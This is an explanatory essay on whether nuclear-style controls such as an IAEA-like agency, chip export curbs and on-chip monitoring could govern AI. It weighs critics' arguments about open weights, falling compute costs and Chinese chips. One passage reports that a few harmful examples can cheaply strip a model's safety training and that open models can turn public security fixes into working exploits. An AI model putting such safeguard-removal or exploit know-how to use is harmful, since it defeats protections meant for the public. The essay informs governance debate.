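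The bill now has a good chance of becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They had also agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress had not yet voted on the package. China had denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

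### Limits built into the chip

Location is the least that a chip could report. A hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature in the chip or its firmware, could also record how much work the chip does, or restrict it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 governance mechanisms, some of them ordinary administrative measures, on a scale that runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" (engineering but no new research) and "requires R&D" to "speculative". These are the ratings for the main proposals:

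| Mechanism | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks by signal delay | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Usage metering | Count the operations a chip performs | Requires R&D |
| Training records | Save evidence of what a chip trained, for inspectors to check | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licences | Slow or stop a chip unless an authority renews its permission | Requires R&D; near-term for weaker versions that use existing security features |
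| Limits on clustering | Restrict fast connections to an approved group of chips | Speculative in the chip; near-term through outside infrastructure |
| Joint approval | Start a large training run only if several parties sign | Speculative |

Usage metering looks closest to existing technology. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. A more secure design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, so they would clearly fit. The difficulty is making them resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

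Expiring licences would give a regulator much more power. In one scheme, a chip whose licence ran out would drop to 1% of its normal performance. The idea has a commercial precedent, since Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But whoever renews the licences could cripple another country's data centres, so many governments would probably refuse to buy such chips. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches suggests that Congress has little enthusiasm for the idea either.

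Limits on clustering aim to let customers use chips individually or in small groups, but not in the huge groups used to train leading models. One proposal would hold connections outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte a second, compared with 600 in the 2022 export rule. But developers are learning to train models over slow connections. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on chips on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links. Such models are small by current standards, but the method is improving.

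Training records would let inspectors check what an owner has trained. The chip's firmware would save snapshots of the model's weights from time to time and send a digital fingerprint of each one to a server that the inspectors trust. Inspectors would later pick some chips, compare the owner's records with the fingerprints, and repeat parts of the training on computers that both sides trust. If the results didn't match, the owner would have to explain why. Nobody has yet worked out a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

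The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. On-chip controls would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. They would not cover most chips already in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests a more modest standard, under which chips need only reveal tampering, not withstand it. IAEA seals work the same way, since anyone can break one but it is hard to do so unnoticed.

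### An agency and a chip treaty

The best-known call for an AI version of the IAEA came from OpenAI. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a May 2023 post, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need one for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Projects above some threshold of capability or compute would answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, demand audits and restrict how developers release their models. Companies could first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them compulsory. The post suggested tracking compute and energy use but did not explain why a state would admit inspectors.

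Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes using access to advanced chips as an incentive for countries to regulate their own largest training runs. An International AI Agency would certify countries whose rules met a common standard. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar exports of advanced chips to countries without that certification. Belfield regards the American export controls as the beginnings of such a regime. The proposal would turn them from an embargo on named rivals into a condition that any country could in principle meet.

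In 2023, Mauricio Baker studied the history of nuclear arms control to see whether inspectors could verify such an agreement. Baker was fairly optimistic, because chips give inspectors something physical to check and the foreseeable problems are no worse than those nuclear inspectors learned to manage. But this holds only if governments prepare. They would have to develop ways to examine chips without exposing the owners' secrets, and start a partial inspection system early so that they could expand it quickly in a crisis.

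Governments have so far only issued statements, and have not created an agency with the right to enter data centres. Twenty-one countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement on AI oversight in September 2026. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

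### Lessons from the Baruch Plan and the IAEA

The first attempt at international nuclear control failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented the United Nations with a plan for an authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with the mines. No country would be able to veto punishment for a violation. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and would not surrender its veto, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb.

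An AI treaty could easily run into the same dispute over who moves first. The leading country would have to expose its most valuable projects, and the others would suspect the rules were meant to keep them behind. Advocates of a chip agency can correctly reply that they are copying the IAEA, which leaves nuclear plants in national hands, and not the authority Baruch proposed. But even this more modest system took time to build. The IAEA opened 11 years after Baruch's speech, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 13 years after that.

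The IAEA's record is mixed. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. Governments responded with a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access in the countries that accept it. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements, but the country refused further access, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed sites. The agency can report such cases to the UN Security Council but can't enforce anything itself, and any of the Council's five permanent members can block action.

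Those five members are also the nuclear powers the treaty recognises, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian facilities they volunteer. An AI agency concerned with the most capable models would have to begin with two of them, the United States and China. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, which allowed each side to inspect the other's missile bases, seem a better precedent for this than the IAEA. But those treaties covered a few kinds of large weapon, and each side already knew roughly what the other had.

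States accepted nuclear safeguards partly in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", proposes a similar exchange for AI. The United States and its allies would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with other members, and withhold chips from countries that might undercut the rules. This exchange would be harder to police than the nuclear one because ordinary power-reactor fuel can't be used as a weapon, whereas a data centre built for medical research can train almost any kind of model.

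Governments also don't agree on what they would be preventing. After Hiroshima, governments knew what a nuclear weapon could do, but with AI some officials worry most about losing control of it, others about terrorists or job losses, and others about falling behind. Without a common fear, a government has little reason to accept inspectors in its data centres. Proponents answer that the early steps don't require a common fear. The United States already wants location checks to enforce its export rules, and the same registers and landmark servers could later support a treaty. This is essentially Baker's argument for building a partial system in advance.

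Proponents also say the agreement's members could enforce it by no longer selling chips to a country that broke the rules. That country would keep the chips it had, but they would wear out and fall further behind the newest ones every year. The threat could be strong against a country that buys all its chips abroad. It would be weaker against China, which is building its own chip industry, and could hardly be used against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

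## Where the comparison fails, and how its defenders reply

Other critics object to the nuclear comparison itself, regardless of what agency or treaty it might lead to, though most of them still want governments to regulate AI.

### The critics' case

*Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) responded to OpenAI's call for an AI version of the IAEA. Stewart argues that it is clear how nuclear weapons could destroy the world, but nobody has yet established a credible path by which AI could. Countries built nuclear safeguards because they agreed the danger was urgent, and they would need similar agreement about AI before acting together.

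In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) share that doubt and add a practical objection. Building a bomb requires special materials that leave measurable traces, and a country denied those materials physically cannot build one. AI is mostly software and has uses throughout society, so they think it would be difficult or impossible to contain.

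The evidence of danger has grown since 2023, at least for cyberattacks. Two models from April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since testing began, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The threat is more definite than the one critics considered in 2023, though governments do not yet agree on it.

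Klyman and Piliero argue that governments have no monopoly on the chips, people or knowledge behind AI, since companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. They would rather limit what countries do with AI than who has it. One precedent they cite is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies restricted dangerous manoeuvres but kept their ships. But they also suggest that countries notify each other before large training runs, and the obvious way to check that countries are doing so is to monitor chips.

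In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn describe nuclear control as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials". A cartel works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Horowitz and Kahn think this is true of plutonium and enriched uranium but not of chips. They accept that export controls gain time, but want governments to rely mainly on standards and existing regulators, as they do for aviation and medicines.

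### Weights can be copied

Unlike enriched uranium, model weights can be copied, so a developer can give them to a million people and still have them. Some developers release theirs as "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

AISI tested how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the leading closed models from four months earlier. AISI also built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

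Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months as of October 2026. Across a wider range of abilities, Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January. The gap may be larger than these scores suggest, because developers can tune models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten on those with secret questions. Even ten months is a short time to prepare for a dangerous ability that nobody can recall.

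Many users of open-weight models have few alternatives. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, with GPUs available in 30 of them. Governments and companies elsewhere can download a small open-weight model and adapt it to run on ordinary servers. Others choose open weights to keep their data private, or to have a model that its developer can't change or withdraw.

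Attackers can use them for the same reasons. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

Defenders of chip controls reply that a copy of a model's weights does nothing until someone runs it on chips. Gomes therefore suggests controlling the hardware instead of the weights, with chips that can prove what they are running and limit unapproved work. This looks practical because ownership is concentrated. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

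The reply is strongest for harms that need many copies of a model running at once, and weak for a single attack. AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated break-in cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models. Data-centre inspectors would not notice so little computing. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less earlier, and nobody proposes to apply safeguards to every gaming computer. How much this matters depends on how quickly the harm grows with the number of copies. Researchers could measure this for cyberattacks by giving the same model different amounts of compute.

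Chip controls could still limit who can train a dangerous model in the first place. Governments could also make developers keep such a model's weights secret. But both open-weight models that AISI tested came from China, so a rule against publishing them would achieve little without Chinese agreement.

### The compute needed keeps falling

A bomb needs about the same mass of material every year. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls, because developers find better methods and prepare better data. Suppose a training run takes 10,000 chips today and the need falls threefold a year. After three years, the same run takes

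10,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 370 chips.

If those are H200s, 370 is about half the number at which the new American rule on rented compute starts to apply.

A common estimate is that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year, but the support for it is weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar figures. Epoch AI estimates that the need halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guesses fourfold. Gundlach and colleagues found a threefold fall in *The Price of Progress* (2025), but they measured the computing needed to run models, which can fall at a different rate from the computing needed to train them.

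More recent estimates for training are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60-fold from a weighted average and 16-fold from a median. The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to the example:

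| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1,250 |
| 3-fold | 370 |
| 10-fold | 10 |
| 50-fold | Fewer than 1 |

The lower rows probably exaggerate what a small group could do, because part of the saving comes from "distillation", in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the large model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, but someone had to train the large model first.

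Some better methods also mainly help developers who already have a lot of compute. One study that Ho discusses compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. For a small training run of 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same result. For a run 30 times as large, it needed 26 times less. The study extrapolated this trend to runs millions of times larger still, so the exact size of the advantage at the scale of real models is uncertain.

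Defenders can fairly reply that the most advanced models need more compute every year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A developer with few chips can repeat what the leaders did earlier but can't keep up with them.

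A rough calculation shows how far behind it would be. If the leaders' compute grows fivefold a year and the need for any given ability falls threefold, their models improve as if compute had grown 15-fold. Take a developer that always has a hundredth of the leaders' compute and knows all the same methods. It trails them by the time that 15-fold yearly growth takes to reach a factor of 100:

log 100 ÷ log 15 ≈ 1.7 years.

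If the compute needed falls tenfold a year instead, the delay shrinks to 1.2 years. Either delay is much less useful against terrorists than against a rival country, because terrorists need only a model good enough for an attack, not the best in the world.

Better evidence would come from choosing one dangerous ability, such as completing AISI's simulated break-in, and tracking the least compute anyone has used to train a model with that ability. Developers would have to disclose more, because many don't publish how much compute they use.

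### Chinese chips and the world's growing stock

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the few firms that now dominate chipmaking will not do so forever, and Chinese substitutes are already on sale. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, expects $12 billion in revenue from them in 2026, according to *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (Tom's Hardware).

So far, though, the production figures favour the defenders. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in equivalents of its H100, the comparison is

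880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%.

Huawei's best chip this year has roughly half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The company plans to launch its next chips in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). But Nvidia's chips are improving too, and *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, projects that the best American chips will go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI gets nearly the same number, though both estimates rely partly on the companies' own plans.

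The tightest constraint on Huawei is high-bandwidth memory. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million will use a slower type, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

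Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. It plans systems of up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's fastest connections currently link 72. The larger systems depend heavily on good software, and Huawei's is immature. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia's.

Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which China greatly expands its memory production. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028. But that is about as much compute as the whole world had at the beginning of 2026, which was a little over 15 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The memory bottleneck therefore seems likely to preserve an American lead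 until 2030, but not to keep China from having a great deal of compute.

China already has a fair amount of compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates its supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. This includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and was around 14% of the world total of about 20 million at the time.

The world's stock of compute is also growing quickly, by 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold over the same time, the number of such models the world could train at once rises almost eightfold a year, a growth rate nuclear inspectors have never had to deal with.

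Rapid growth does help defenders in one way. If every new chip carried a tracking feature from now on and the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, today's untracked chips would make up only 15% of the total after two years:

1 ÷ 2.6² ≈ 0.15.

The old chips would still exist, however, and falling compute needs would make them more useful for training dangerous models.

Huawei's next chips should provide some evidence on how long the bottleneck will last. When analysts took apart its leading 2025 chip, they found processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. If the 2027 chips contain only Chinese parts and Huawei can make them in large numbers, the critics' case will be much stronger.

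### Reactor fuel and training runs

A power reactor can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium from spent fuel. Klyman and Piliero think this makes nuclear control much easier. The United States pursues agreements with nearly 50 countries under which each partner receives reactor fuel and promises not to enrich uranium.

The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less sharp than critics of the comparison suggest, because centrifuges can enrich uranium for either use. But the fuel itself can be clearly classified by its enrichment. An inspector who measures 5% enrichment knows that the uranium can't explode in a bomb, whatever its owner intends.

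A training run for a model that will design medicines and one for a model that will design poisons could use the same chips for the same number of weeks and perform the same kinds of arithmetic. They would differ in their data and the developer's purpose, which an inspector can't learn from a power meter. They might not differ at all, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

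Finished models are also easy to make more dangerous. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. AISI has found that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes. Enriching reactor fuel to bomb grade, by contrast, takes a plant full of centrifuges, which inspectors have some chance of noticing.

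Horowitz and Kahn add that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat it. AI is more like engines or electricity, which gradually became more useful. There is no obvious point at which it becomes a weapon and an inspector should raise the alarm. They accept that "superintelligence" could be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are worried about that exception, so the two sides disagree here mostly about where AI is heading.

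One way to draw a line anyway is by size. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. An H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If 10,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed, they would reach the threshold in

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

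An inspector could count those operations without knowing their purpose. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model of the same ability will take about 4 × 10²³ operations after three years, far below the threshold. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more harmless projects.

Inspectors could also test the finished model, as AISI does for hacking ability. This is probably the closest thing AI has to measuring enrichment. Testing shows what a model can do, whatever its developer intended. But it happens after training, when the developer may already have copied the weights, and a later user can modify the model.

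Developers could also design AI systems so that inspectors can tell them apart. Hickey (2024) draws this lesson from the 1987 treaty that banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Researchers could test the idea by giving inspectors the records of training runs with different purposes and checking whether the inspectors can sort the runs by purpose, including when the developer tries to deceive them.

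### Learning from a case that differs

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that many of those lessons don't depend on the two technologies being closely alike.

Some of the works borrow concepts, as Stafford and colleagues did when they combined ideas about nuclear arms races and patent competition in a model. In it, work on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Others look for warnings. Ord found that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and concluded that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them a long lead. History can also make bold proposals easier to discuss, as when Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the idea of international control behind the Baruch Plan.

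Hatz's selection probably favours authors who find the comparison useful. It leaves out works that make no recommendations for AI or that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Even so, most of the works on an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. Several favour controlling chips because software is hard to monitor, so they accept much of what Afina and Lewis say about AI but draw a different conclusion.

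Hatz gives a good answer to anyone who thinks the nuclear comparison is useless, but the critics' main claim is the narrower one that controls modelled on nuclear ones would not work for AI. A concept or a warning can be borrowed from a very different technology, but withholding chips works only if chips are hard to replace and a dangerous project needs a lot of them. Nuclear history can't establish either condition. The evidence on Chinese production supports the view that chips will be hard to replace for the next few years. However, open weights and falling compute needs are strong evidence against the need for a lot of chips, at least for any danger that doesn't require the newest models.
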